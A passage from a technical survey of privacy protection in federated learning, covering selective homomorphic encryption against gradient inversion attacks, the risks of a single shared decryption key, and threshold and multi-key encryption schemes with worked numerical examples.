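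They used one attack on images, Inverting Gradients, and two on text. LAMP uses a language model to help search for a text whose gradient matches the client's. *DAGER* (2024) exploits the structure of attention layers, which relate words to one another in a language model. It recovered exact copies of the texts in batches of up to 128 when clients used no protection.

The table shows the smallest share of the gradient that clients had to encrypt to reach a set level of protection. For images, the reconstruction had to differ from the original by at least 0.3 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. For text, the reconstruction had to score at most 0.2 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared tokens. A dash means a criterion did not reach that level at any share tested.

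| Attack and model | Data | Sensitivity | Gradient × weight | Gradient size | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, LeNet | CIFAR-100 images | 30% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Inverting Gradients, larger image network | CIFAR-100 images | 30% | 30% | 20% | – |
| LAMP, BERT | CoLA sentences | – | 60% | 40% | – |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | CoLA sentences | – | 50% | 10% | – |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | SST-2 film reviews | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
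| DAGER, GPT-2 | CoLA sentences | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | SST-2 film reviews | 0.2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Gradient size was the most reliable criterion, and it needs no extra computation because clients already calculate the gradient. Sensitivity did well against DAGER but failed against LAMP in two of three settings. Weight size was ineffective against LAMP and Inverting Gradients, but it matched or beat every other criterion against DAGER. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because DAGER relies on a small part of the attention layers, where large weights tend to be concentrated.

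Their sensitivity score differs slightly from the one in FedML-HE because it measures how the gradient responds to changes in the model's inputs, while the FedML-HE formula uses the labels. Even an approximate version of their score took about 57 minutes to compute for BERT and 44 minutes for GPT-2, compared with a tenth of a second or less for gradient × weight.

Encrypting whole layers worked badly. LAMP still scored 0.71 when GPT-2's attention layers, about 23% of the gradient, were encrypted. It scored between 0.74 and 0.86 when a single fifth of the network was encrypted, depending on which fifth. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also tested an attacker that saw the gradients of only some parts of a language model. Neither this restriction nor moderately larger batches removed the leak.

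The average share of tokens recovered can also understate the damage. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, studied a related setting in which the client runs only the first layers of a model. Access to the gradients raised the share of recovered tokens from 94.2% to 97.4%, but it raised the share of 32-token documents recovered without error from 13.7% to 37.8%.

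### Clients with different data and devices

A shared mask works best when clients have similar data. If each client chooses its own entries, everyone has to decrypt every entry that any client encrypted, so if ten clients each picked a different 10%, everyone would have to decrypt the whole model. In *SenseCrypt*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that the encrypted share grew as they gave ten clients increasingly different images. They also found that slow devices delay everyone. When they raised the encrypted share from 10% to 90%, encryption and decryption time grew less than fivefold for a client with six processors, but more than tenfold for a client with one.

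SenseCrypt groups clients with similar data and lets faster devices encrypt more. In tests with 20 clients of mixed speeds, MaskCrypt, an earlier selective encryption system, took more than 33 times as long as unencrypted training on one image dataset and more than 20 times as long on another. SenseCrypt reduced training time by 58 to 63% compared with MaskCrypt, and by 81 to 89% compared with encrypting everything. By these figures, it still took at least seven times as long as unencrypted training.

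These comparisons use Paillier and encrypt each number separately, because SenseCrypt's clients pick scattered parameters that do not fit well into packed ciphertexts. This baseline is slow. At the speeds given earlier, encrypting 1% of a model with unpacked Paillier would take longer than encrypting the whole model with packed CKKS.

Matching encryption to the device also gives owners of slow devices less protection. In Li and colleagues' settings for one dataset, the fastest client had to encrypt entries that made up at least 93% of its total sensitivity score, but a client with a tenth of that capacity had to cover at least 59%. They tested the slowest clients against an attack that infers the labels in a batch. Encrypting only 3 to 6% of the parameters made the attack much worse at counting the examples with each label, but the test did not measure whether an attacker could reconstruct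 the images.

In SenseCrypt, each client also sends its sensitivity scores to the server once without encryption, although it can add noise to them. Each score is the absolute value of a weight times its gradient entry, so a server that knows the weights could work out the size of each gradient entry. FedML-HE avoids this by encrypting the scores.

### Fine-tuning language models

Organisations that adapt an existing language model to their own texts often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains only two much smaller matrices, B and A. The adapted weights are W₀ + BA. Clients therefore send far fewer parameters, but an attacker can still recover text from them.

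*SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypts part of A, because A acts directly on the client's data. When the server multiplies B by A, one encrypted entry in a column of A turns the whole matching column of the product into ciphertext, so SHE-LoRA encrypts entire columns. Clients score each column by multiplying the size of its weights by the size of the inputs that reach it, which takes a single pass through the model. The clients and the server agree on a common set of columns to encrypt, and the clients move these to one side of the matrix to pack them into CKKS ciphertexts. This also makes it harder for an attacker to tell which columns are missing.

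Liu and colleagues tested SHE-LoRA against the DAGER attack on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They used larger matrices than they assigned to clients in their training tests, which gave the attacker one advantage because DAGER works better on larger matrices. They encrypted only one column. The scores below are ROUGE-1 out of 100 on film reviews from SST-2.

| Texts in the batch | No protection | SHE-LoRA |
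|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.3 | 66.4 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 42.3 | 0 |

With four texts, the attack still recovered about two thirds of the tokens. With larger batches it recovered none, but this shows only that DAGER fails in its usual form. DAGER checks whether each possible token fits the gradient, and according to Liu and colleagues the missing column breaks this check. An attack designed for missing columns might still recover tokens.

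SHE-LoRA matched the accuracy of a leading unencrypted method for fine-tuning on devices of different sizes. With 10% of the parameters encrypted, SHE-LoRA took 262 seconds to encrypt them and produced 1.9 gigabytes of ciphertext, while a version of MaskCrypt that used Paillier took 15,375 seconds and produced 5.3 gigabytes. Both systems encrypted the same share of parameters, so the savings come mainly from packing rather than from a better choice of parameters.

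### What kind of guarantee this is

Full encryption protects every entry equally, and breaking it without the key means solving the hard mathematical problem behind the scheme. Better gradient inversion methods do not weaken this protection, because the attacker has no gradient to invert.

The unencrypted entries in a selective scheme have no such protection. The evidence for leaving them readable is that specific attacks failed in specific tests. Encrypting 10% of LeNet was enough against the 2019 attack. Gu and colleagues needed 20 to 30% against a newer attack on the same network, though they also used a different standard for success. A server can also store the unencrypted entries and try again when a better attack appears.

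Gu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for encrypting the largest gradient entries:

‖x* − x₀‖ ≥ ‖g* − g₀‖ / C

Here x₀ is the real example, x* is the attacker's reconstruction, g₀ and g* are their gradients, and C limits how quickly the gradient can change with the input. If the reconstruction gets large encrypted entries wrong, the right-hand side is large and the reconstruction must be far from the original. But if the unencrypted entries are enough to identify the example, the reconstruction gets the encrypted entries right too, and the bound is zero.

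Jin and colleagues make a more formal argument based on differential privacy, in which a number ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy. They give encrypted entries an ε of 0 and add random noise with scale b to the others. Each unencrypted entry that one person's data can change by at most Δ then adds Δ/b to the total ε.

If the values of Δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and clients encrypt a random share p of the entries, the total falls to (1 − p) of what it would be with noise alone. If they encrypt the same share but choose the entries with the largest Δ, it falls to (1 − p)², because the remaining entries are fewer and have a smaller Δ on average. With p = 0.3, the total falls to 70% with a random choice and 49% with the largest Δ.

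The guarantee therefore depends on the noise, which is optional in FedML-HE. Without it, b is zero and the argument gives no limit. The noise required is also large. LeNet has 88,648 parameters, so even with the top 30% encrypted, an ε of 1 would require a noise scale of about 21,700, while no entry can change by more than 1. More careful accounting reduces the noise required, but this calculation does not show that the model would still be useful.

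The argument also treats the mask as fixed in advance, but the clients compute it from their private data. In the small linear model above, the sensitivity scores are the sizes of the person's inputs, so the mask would show the server which input was larger. Averaging over many people and clients weakens this leak, but the formula does not include the leak at all.

Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, derive a lower limit on the attacker's average squared error E:

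E ≥ m / ( D(1 − z)/σ² · G + λ )

m is the number of values in one example, D is the number of parameters, z is the fraction of entries that are encrypted, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the unencrypted entries. G measures how strongly those entries respond to the input, and λ reflects what the attacker already knows about typical data. Encrypting more entries, choosing the most responsive ones or adding more noise all raise the limit. Without noise, the limit is zero.

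The limit was weak in practice, staying low for two image networks, MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18, until more than 90% of the parameters were encrypted. One reason is that training tolerates little noise. Huang and colleagues found no noticeable effect on training when σ was 0.000001, but at 0.001 ResNet-18's final loss rose from 1.64 to 2.55, and at 1 training failed. With σ at 0.000001 and 90% of ResNet-18 encrypted, D(1 − z)/σ² is about 10¹⁸, so the limit is close to zero unless the unencrypted entries barely change with the image. A low limit means only that this theory cannot rule out a successful attack, and an attack may still fail.

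Some newer systems protect the unencrypted entries as well. In *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025), Korkmaz and Rao describe FAS, which encrypts a fixed share of the weights without scoring them. It adds noise to the rest and scrambles their bits. Training an image network on medical scans took 52 minutes with FAS and 610 minutes with full encryption. The server applies a scrambling key itself, so the scrambling seems to protect updates more from outsiders who intercept them than from the server.

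The privacy results for FAS are hard to interpret. Korkmaz and Rao report an image-similarity score of 58% with a tenth of the weights encrypted, and consider this better than the 52% for FedML-HE and 55% for MaskCrypt. If the score compares the attacker's images with the originals, as it usually does, a higher score means weaker protection.

*SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) encrypts a parameter only if enough clients mark it as sensitive. Parameters that are sensitive for just a few clients stay on those clients' devices, and clients add differential privacy noise to the rest before sending them. This keeps the encrypted part small even when clients' data differ, and protects every uploaded parameter. A separate trusted server holds the decryption key.

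*HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) selects parts of the data instead of parts of the update. One network trains on the most sensitive features and stays encrypted throughout, with the key split among the parties, while a second, unencrypted network trains on the rest. The system combines the two networks' outputs to make predictions. Kaynak and colleagues report the same accuracy as ordinary federated learning.

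The second network's gradients remain readable, so HADES's privacy depends on its choice of features. As an example, Kaynak and colleagues choose them with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation in the data. Those combinations may not include the most private information. A rare diagnosis unrelated to a patient's other data could fall outside the main combinations and still be the fact the patient most wants to hide.

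## The weakness of a single shared key

Encrypting a whole update protects it only from people who lack the decryption key. An attacker needs that key and a client's ciphertext to read the client's update. Many systems give every client the same key, so the attacker can use a copy from any client.

In the toy BFV example, the secret key is −1 and one client's encryption of 3 is the pair (572, 274). Anyone who has both can compute 572 − 274 = 298, which gives 3 after dividing by 100 and rounding. The clients do the same calculation in every round to decrypt the total. The scheme does not restrict a key holder to decrypting sums, and a ciphertext does not show whether it contains a sum or a single update.

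In systems with a shared key, the server receives the ciphertexts but never the key, while the clients have the key but receive only the encrypted average. If the server colludes with even one client, they can read every update the server has received under that key, including any it has kept from earlier rounds, even if all the other clients are honest. In the 2017 masking protocol, the server would need help from at least t clients and could read only one round's updates.

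The same leak can happen by accident. If a faulty server sends one hospital's ciphertext to another hospital in place of the average, the second hospital's software will decrypt it.

### Who holds the key

In FedML-HE's default set-up, every client holds the key. The clients can also have a trusted authority generate the key pair and distribute it to them. This adds a place from which the key can leak, because the authority may keep a copy.

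In other systems only one party holds the decryption key. In vertical federated learning this can be the coordinator or the party with the labels. In horizontal federated learning it can be the server, as in the encrypted systems that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe. Encryption then protects the updates from eavesdroppers and other clients, but the server can read them all without anyone's help.

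The table compares what follows when something goes wrong. A thief who steals the key still needs ciphertexts to learn anything.

| Event | Every client holds the key | An authority creates the key and gives it to the clients | One party holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief can target any client | The thief can target any client or the authority | The thief has one target |
| Collusion with the server | Any one client is enough | Any one client or the authority is enough | Only the key holder can help; a server with the key needs nobody |
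| Intercepted traffic | Any client that intercepts an update can read it | Any client or the authority can read it | Only the key holder can read it |
| Loss of the key | A client can get a new copy from another | The authority or another client can supply a copy | Nobody can decrypt the results, and training stops |
| Authority or key holder offline | No effect after set-up | Training continues, but the authority cannot admit clients or replace the key | Training stops at the next decryption |

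Extra copies of the key make it harder to lose but easier to steal. When one party holds the only copy, a failed disk can end the training. If a hundred clients hold copies, the training would survive almost any accident, but an attacker could steal the key from any one of them.

Researchers often call both kinds of failure a "single point of failure". Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use the phrase for a single key, because an attacker might obtain it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TAPFed*, use it for the single server in most secure aggregation systems, whether these use encryption or masks. A server crash stops the training but reveals nothing, whereas a thief with a copy of the key can read updates while training continues, so the clients may never find out.

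A second server would help with the crash but not with the theft, and it would give attackers another place to find ciphertexts. In TAPFed, clients send encrypted updates to several servers, and the system tolerates a limited number of dishonest ones. It uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one agreed result, such as a weighted sum. Under Xu and colleagues' general definition, such a scheme starts with a master secret key from which all the others are derived. Adding servers does not remove the need to guard that master key.

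### How the risk grows with the number of clients

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of breaking into each client during the training, independently of the others. With n clients, the probability of obtaining at least one copy of the key is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 1%. The last column gives the probability that the attacker has the key and also gets the ciphertexts by breaking into the server, which has an independent 1% chance.

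| Clients | At least one copy of the key exposed | Key and server both exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

Without encryption, the attacker would need to break into only the server, and would have a 1% chance of success. With 20 clients, a shared key reduces that chance to less than 0.2%. With 100 clients, it reduces the chance by only a little more than a third, and with 1,000 it gives almost no protection against an attacker who can break into the server.

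Real break-ins are not independent. If all the clients run the same software, one flaw may expose them all. In the extreme case, where the attacker gets into every client or none, the chance of a leak stays at 1% for any number of clients. The same flaw might also expose the server, which would make the figures in the last column too low.

Replacing the key regularly limits the damage, because a stolen key decrypts only the ciphertexts made with it. The clients also need a new key whenever one of them leaves, since the departing client can keep its copy.

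### What the security proofs leave out

The security proof for FedML-HE covers what Jin and colleagues call a single-key adversary, a semi-honest attacker who can corrupt either the server or any group of clients, but not both. An attacker who controls the server sees only ciphertexts and cannot decrypt them. An attacker who controls clients has the key, but not the other clients' ciphertexts. The proof does not cover an attacker who controls both the server and a client, and who could therefore decrypt the other clients' ciphertexts.

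Jin and colleagues acknowledge that in their default set-up, an attacker who controls the server and any client can decrypt the updates of honest clients. They suggest threshold encryption, in which several clients have to cooperate to decrypt. For this scheme they define a separate adversary that can corrupt the server and some clients together. They kept the single key for most of the paper because this problem was not its focus.

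A proof that a system is secure against a semi-honest server and against semi-honest clients may therefore not cover a server and clients working together. FedML-HE's definition also does not mention a client that intercepts another client's traffic. Such a client would have both the key and a ciphertext without the server's help.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues deal with interception by assuming a private channel between each client and the server. They argue that if the server also does not collude with anyone, all the clients but one can pool what they know and still learn nothing about the last client's update beyond what the average and their own updates reveal. If the server might collude with clients, single-key encryption does not provide aggregator obliviousness, which must hold even when some clients share their secrets with the server.

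### Which frameworks use one key

NVIDIA's FLARE still uses a shared key for encrypted horizontal training. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* (2021), a set-up program creates one set of CKKS keys for the whole project. It writes the secret key into every client's start-up folder but not the server's. The program selects a symmetric mode, in which clients encrypt with the secret key, so every client needs it to take part. Whoever runs the program could also keep a copy.

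The same program appears in NVIDIA's current documentation, on the page *nvflare.lighter.impl.he module*. Administrators also need it for encrypted horizontal training of boosted trees, according to NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost*, a guide for version 2.7.2 and later.

NVIDIA FLARE 2.8.0 lets participants create their own private keys, so these never pass through the project administrator. However, NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes this only for the keys behind the certificates that prove each participant's identity, and does not mention the homomorphic key.

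For vertical training with boosted trees, FLARE follows the same pattern as SecureBoost, so the party with the labels can see the other parties' sums of gradients. NVIDIA lists this as an open risk and suggests specialised hardware or more advanced homomorphic encryption as possible solutions.

FLARE also offers a way to hide updates from the server without a shared homomorphic key. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*, the server can add the updates together inside protected hardware, which is meant to shield the calculation from the people who run the machine. The clients then have to trust the hardware.

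The other frameworks vary:

- **FATE** includes SecureBoost, whose published design gives the only Paillier key to the party with the labels.
- **IBM's federated learning software** had no threshold key management when Jin and colleagues compared it with FLARE and their own system. In IBM's *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy*, each party has to supply a certificate and an RSA key file. These can prove the party's identity and protect keys in transit, but they do not divide the decryption key.
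- **Flower** includes a masking protocol that has no key for decrypting updates. The Flower user mohammad, in *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption and Flower*, also shares an example app in which the server adds the encrypted updates and then decrypts the total. A server that can do this can also decrypt each update. The app is a demonstration with made-up updates, and encryption is off by default.
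- **FedML-HE** supports threshold keys, but its default is one key for all clients.

### When one key is a reasonable choice

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues write that a single key is the simplest and most efficient form of homomorphic encryption for federated learning if every client has a private channel to the server and nobody colludes. Each client can decrypt the average without waiting for the others. Systems that split the key need an extra exchange, and in some of them the noise that protects the key can double the amount of data sent. The paper's main contribution is a protocol with several keys, so they are not recommending a single key for general use.

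A shared key suits clients that trust one another but not the server. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues think this kind of trust is realistic among hospitals, which often know one another and can sign agreements before training starts. Laws and shared interests give them further reasons to keep those agreements. The server is the greater risk because it receives every update.

A contract could forbid the hospitals from giving the key to anyone else and the server's operator from passing on ciphertexts. It could also require each hospital to keep the key on a secure device and replace it on a schedule. Such terms are most convincing when there are only a handful of institutions and the server is run by an outside company that has no use for the data. A small group is also less likely to leak the key. With five hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a break-in, the risk is about 5%.

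The arrangement is much weaker if one of the hospitals runs the server, as a consortium might prefer in order to save money. That hospital then has both the key and everyone's ciphertexts, so it can read an update without colluding with anyone. Competing banks have more reason than hospitals to look at one another's data. A service with a million phones cannot rely on contracts in the same way, and anyone who extracts the key from one phone has the key for all of them.

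Contracts also do little against outsiders, because a thief who breaks into two of the organisations is not bound by them. Even a breach by one of the signatories would be hard to prove, because someone with the key and a copied ciphertext can decrypt it on any computer without the other clients noticing.

FLARE addresses interception separately. NVIDIA gives each participant a start-up kit with its own credentials, which the parties use to authenticate one another. NVIDIA explains that in an earlier product, Clara Train, clients send their updates over encrypted connections based on certificates, and a third party runs the set-up tool and distributes the certificates to the hospitals. This provides the private channels but does not protect against collusion.

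### Hiding a client's key from the other clients

All the clients in the hybrid encryption system that Correia and colleagues built have the same BFV secret key. A client that intercepts another's message can therefore recover the symmetric key sent with the update and use it to read the update. Costa and colleagues add protection against interception to this system.

The masking method hides the symmetric key before the client encrypts it. A trusted authority gives each client a random mask and sends the server a copy. Suppose the symmetric key is 30 and the mask is 85, with arithmetic modulo 101. The client adds them to get 14 and sends a BFV encryption of 14. The server subtracts 85 from the ciphertext, which leaves an encryption of 30, and continues as before. Another client that intercepts the message can decrypt it, but it finds only 14. Since every possible symmetric key would give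 14 with a suitable mask, the intercepting client learns nothing about the key from this number.

The other method uses RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. The client encrypts its symmetric key with BFV and then encrypts the result with the server's RSA public key. Only the server can remove this outer layer.

Costa and colleagues tested both methods with the same network, handwritten digits and 12 clients as Correia and colleagues.

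| | Accuracy | Client's upload | Extra time for the client | Extra time for the server, per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 97.39% | 1.79 MB | – | – |
| Masking | 98.35% | 1.79 MB | 0.018 s, once | 0.0014 s |
| RSA, 3,072-bit key | 98.04% | 1.31 times as large | 0.35 s | 12.0 s |
| RSA, 4,096-bit key | 97.28% | 1.22 times as large | 0.38 s | 19.3 s |

The differences in accuracy are probably due to chance, because neither method changes the training. The extra time is small compared with the roughly 1,400 seconds the server needs to convert one client's update. If conversion were faster, the extra time for RSA would matter more.

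Most of that overhead comes from how Costa and colleagues apply RSA. A 3,072-bit key can encrypt only 318 bytes at a time in their system, so the client cuts the BFV ciphertext into 5,743 pieces and encrypts each one. They call this unavoidable, but the usual practice is to encrypt a long message with a fast symmetric cipher and use RSA only for that cipher's short key, which would take a single RSA operation. An ordinary encrypted connection between each client and the server, like the ones FLARE uses, would also stop the interception.

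Another drawback of RSA is that a large quantum computer could break it, whereas no such attack on BFV is known. A client that records the traffic now and keeps its copy of the BFV key might be able to read the updates once such a computer exists.

Costa and colleagues consider malicious clients, but assume that these clients follow the protocol and do nothing worse than intercept messages. They also assume that nobody interferes with the set-up and that the server does not collude with any client. A server and client that colluded could read the other clients' updates, because the server already removes the mask or the RSA layer in every round and any client can decrypt what remains. Each client receives its symmetric key once, during set-up, so collusion would expose all the updates it sends with that key.

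The trusted authority is another weak point. It creates the BFV keys, every client's symmetric key and the masks, so anyone who breaks into it and has the clients' traffic can read their updates. The authority does much the same job as the trusted key dealer in Nguyen and colleagues' design, which Costa and colleagues present their system as avoiding. They leave "residual trust in a single HE secret key" to future work.

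### Splitting updates among the clients

*Skefl* (Zhao, 2022) addresses collusion while keeping a single key. It assumes that at most f clients, fewer than half of the total, collude with the server. Each client splits its encrypted update into f + 1 pieces that add up to the whole, keeps one, and sends the others to f randomly chosen clients. Each client then adds up the pieces it holds and sends the encrypted sum to the server.

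Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 12, 30 and 7, with f = 1 and arithmetic modulo 101. The table shows the numbers inside the ciphertexts.

| | Keeps | Sends | Receives | Sum sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 45 | 68 to B | 17 from C | 62 |
| Client B | 50 | 81 to C | 68 from A | 17 |
| Client C | 91 | 17 to A | 81 from B | 71 |

The server adds the three encrypted sums without reading them. The clients decrypt the result, 150, which gives the correct total of 49 modulo 101. If B colludes with the server, B can decrypt A's sum, 62, and knows the piece 68, but still can't work out A's update because C's piece is mixed into that sum. Zhao encrypts the sums because the server could otherwise add them up and learn the new model.

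The security proof shows only that someone without the key cannot tell encrypted sums apart. A colluding client has the key, so the proof does not cover it, and protection against such a client depends entirely on how the updates are split.

Under the published rules, nothing hides a client's update if all the pieces it sends go to colluders and no honest client sends it a piece. In a single round with three clients and one colluder, a given honest client has a 1/4 chance of being exposed this way. With nine clients and four colluders, the chance is 1/70 × 1/16, or about one in 1,100. Training can take hundreds of rounds.

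Skefl also needs private channels between the clients, because they encrypt the pieces of their updates with the shared key. A client that intercepted all the traffic could decrypt the pieces and reconstruct the updates.

Each client sends f pieces, each as long as the update. With 101 clients and f = 50, each client sends the equivalent of 50 encrypted updates per round. Zhao rejects multi-key encryption partly because its overhead grows in proportion to the number of clients, which could reach tens of millions for phones. Skefl's traffic per client also grows in proportion to that number. A client that drops out after receiving pieces spoils the total, although the others can split their updates again because they keep the originals.

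Zhao tested the protocol on ten machines, each with 40 processor cores, using small networks and four image datasets. Accuracy passed 80% within ten rounds, close to ordinary federated averaging. Aggregation took 24 to 38% longer. Splitting the updates took a few seconds for the simpler images and tens of seconds for the others. The listed settings select a tenth of the ten clients in each round. Taken literally, this means only one client takes part per round, so its update is not combined with any others.

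## Splitting the decryption key among clients

In threshold homomorphic encryption (threshold HE), clients share a common public key, as in the standard protocol, but nobody ever holds the matching secret key. Each client has a share of it, and several clients have to cooperate to decrypt a message. Gilad Asharov and colleagues published the idea in 2012 for the family of schemes that includes BFV and CKKS. Many federated learning systems follow a version that Christian Mouchet and colleagues published in 2021.

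### Creating a key that nobody holds

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe the protocol for both BFV and CKKS. It uses the same quantities as single-key encryption: a secret key s, a public key (p₀, p₁), a scaling factor Δ and small random errors.

1. **Key shares.** Each client i draws its own random share sᵢ. The secret key is the sum s = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, which nobody calculates.
2. **Public key.** All the clients use the same random p₁. Client i publishes bᵢ = −sᵢ·p₁ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ hides its share. Adding up these pieces gives p₀ = −s·p₁ + e, where e is the sum of the errors. This has the same form as an ordinary public key for s.
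3. **Encryption.** Each client encrypts its update under this public key exactly as in single-key encryption, which gives a pair (c₀, c₁).
4. **Addition.** The server adds up the ciphertexts and sends the clients the total (c₀, c₁), or only c₁.
5. **Partial decryption.** Each client returns hᵢ = sᵢ·c₁ + e′ᵢ. The extra error e′ᵢ, called smudging noise, hides information about the key.
6. **Combination.** Adding the pieces gives c₀ + h₁ + … + hₙ = c₀ + s·c₁ + noise, which is Δ times the total update plus noise. Dividing by Δ gives the total, and BFV also rounds it.

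The following example shows the whole process with single numbers, using a modulus of 1000, Δ = 100 and p₁ = 57. Clients A, B and C have the updates 1, 2 and 4.

| | Key share | Piece of public key | Update | Ciphertext | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 123 | 990 | 1 | (426, 741) | 12 |
| Client B | 456 | 7 | 2 | (674, 803) | 990 |
| Client C | 789 | 28 | 4 | (626, 513) | 976 |
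| Sum modulo 1000 | 368 | 25 | 7 | (726, 57) | 978 |

Client A, for example, multiplies its share by the second half of the encrypted total, 123 × 57 = 7011, which is 11 modulo 1000. It adds smudging noise of 1 and sends 12. Adding the first half of the total to the three partial decryptions gives 726 + 12 + 990 + 976 = 2704, or 704 modulo 1000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 7.

The partial decryptions work only for the total. Adding their sum, 978, to the first half of A's own ciphertext gives 404, so A's update would appear to be 4. The numbers are too small to be secure, and 726 is close to 700 only by chance. The example also leaves out the error in the second half of each ciphertext, because its key shares are much larger than real ones and would multiply that error.

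### Requiring every client, or only some

In this version, all n clients have to help decrypt. If one client keeps its share secret, the others cannot work out the key, even if they all collude with the server. They could still find that client's update by subtracting their own updates from the total.

When decryption needs every client's share of the key, one absent client blocks it for everyone, even if that client sent no update in that round. If a client permanently loses its share, the group has to create a new key.

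Hosseini, Chen and Khisti avoid this by adding Shamir sharing to the set-up. Each client splits its key share into pieces, one for every client, and sends them through the server in encrypted form. Each client then adds up the pieces it receives to get a Shamir share of the whole key s. Any t clients can decrypt together.

In the example, suppose t = 2 and the three clients hide their key shares in the lines 123 + 10x, 456 + 20x and 789 + 5x. The lines add up to 368 + 35x modulo 1000. Client A therefore ends up with 403, B with 438 and C with 473. A and B could recover the key as 2 × 403 − 438 = 368, but they never do so openly. Each applies its factor, 2 or −1, inside its partial decryption:

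- A: 2 × 403 × 57 + 1 = 943 (mod 1000)
- B: −438 × 57 − 2 = 32 (mod 1000)

Adding these to 726 gives 701, which again rounds to 7, and C did not have to take part.

A client has to apply its factor before it adds the noise, because fractions such as 3/2 can become very large numbers in modular arithmetic, and multiplying the noise by such a number would make the message unrecoverable. The factors depend on which clients are decrypting, so the server has to choose the group first. If a chosen client drops out before it answers, the server has to choose a new group and ask again.

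A higher threshold t protects the key better but makes decryption less reliable. Suppose there are 20 clients, an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each during training, and each client is offline in 10% of rounds.

| Clients needed to decrypt | Chance that the attacker gets the key | Chance that enough clients are online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared key) | 18% | over 99.99% |
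| 2 | 1.7% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | about 1 in 730,000 | over 99.99% |
| 11 | practically zero | over 99.99% |
| 15 | practically zero | 98.9% |
| 20 (all) | practically zero | 12% |

A low threshold is enough against independent break-ins, but collusion requires a higher one, because any t clients (where t is the threshold) who obtain the ciphertexts can read every update encrypted under that key. With a threshold of 11 out of 20, a majority would have to collude, and decryption would still work with nine clients offline.

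### Clients that join or leave

A new client can encrypt its updates immediately because the encryption key is public. But until it receives a share of the decryption key, its privacy depends entirely on the clients that hold shares.

With Shamir shares, t existing clients can give a new client a share without changing the key. Suppose client D joins the example at x = 4, where the line 368 + 35x equals 508. A sends −2 × 403 = 194 and B sends 3 × 438 = 314, both modulo 1000, and D adds them to get 508.

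The version of this method that Hosseini and colleagues published has a serious flaw. The factors −2 and 3 are public, so D can divide them out and find A's and B's shares, which are enough to rebuild the key. A single new client could therefore do what should take t clients. Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu warn of this leak in *Mario* and prevent it with masks that cancel when added. If A adds 250 and B subtracts 250, D receives 444 and 64, which still add up to 508 but no longer reveal the shares.

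Clients that leave may keep their old shares. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the remaining holders refresh their shares by adding Shamir shares of zero. The secret key and public key stay the same, but old shares no longer combine with new ones. The holders can change the threshold at the same time. Refreshing does not help if t old shares have already leaked, because those are enough to recover the unchanged key.

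How often the group should create an entirely new key is less clear. Hosseini and colleagues do it once, before training. Every pair of clients must exchange pieces, but this traffic does not depend on the size of the model. With 100 clients and the settings Hosseini and colleagues use, each client would send about 6 megabytes in total. In tests with 128 clients, creating one key before training was slower than creating simple all-client keys in every round if training was short, but faster if it was long.

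Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics*, create new keys in every round because of an attack published in 2026 on schemes in which the decrypting clients know who else is in the group. An attacker who collects partial decryptions from different groups can cancel the smudging noise and recover key shares. The attack casts doubt on the single set-up of Hosseini and colleagues, who reuse one key with changing groups.

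### A separate key for every client

Multi-key HE needs no joint set-up because each client creates its own key pair independently, and the server combines ciphertexts made under different keys. Hao Chen and colleagues published multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS in 2019. In their schemes, the encrypted total consists of the sum of all the clients' c₀ values and a separate c₁ for each client. For decryption, each client multiplies its c₁ by its secret key, adds noise, and returns the result.

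Ma, Naas and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption*, noticed that these partial decryptions expose every update in federated learning, because the server still has each client's original ciphertext and can add a client's partial decryption to that client's c₀ instead of to the total. Suppose client A encrypts its update of 1 under its own public key, 990, and sends (971, 741). It later returns the partial decryption 123 × 741 + 1, which is 144 modulo 1000. The server adds 971 and 144, gets 115 modulo 1000, and reads the update as 1. The server can do this without a colluding client and while following the protocol.

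Ma and colleagues fixed this by adding the clients' public keys into a single key that every client encrypts with. The server then sends back only the second half of the encrypted total, c₁, and each client's partial decryption works only on that total. They call the scheme xMK-CKKS and describe it as multi-key HE, but its formulas are those of threshold HE with all n clients, so it has the same weaknesses. Hosseini and colleagues point out that decryption fails if a client drops out, and that the group has to create and distribute new keys when a client joins.

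Ma and colleagues prove security against collusion between the server and fewer than n − 1 clients, while Morona-Mínguez and colleagues allow for up to n − 1 dishonest clients. The protection is the same, because n − 1 clients can subtract their own updates from the total to find the remaining client's update. Ma and colleagues exclude this case, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues treat what those clients learn as part of the result.

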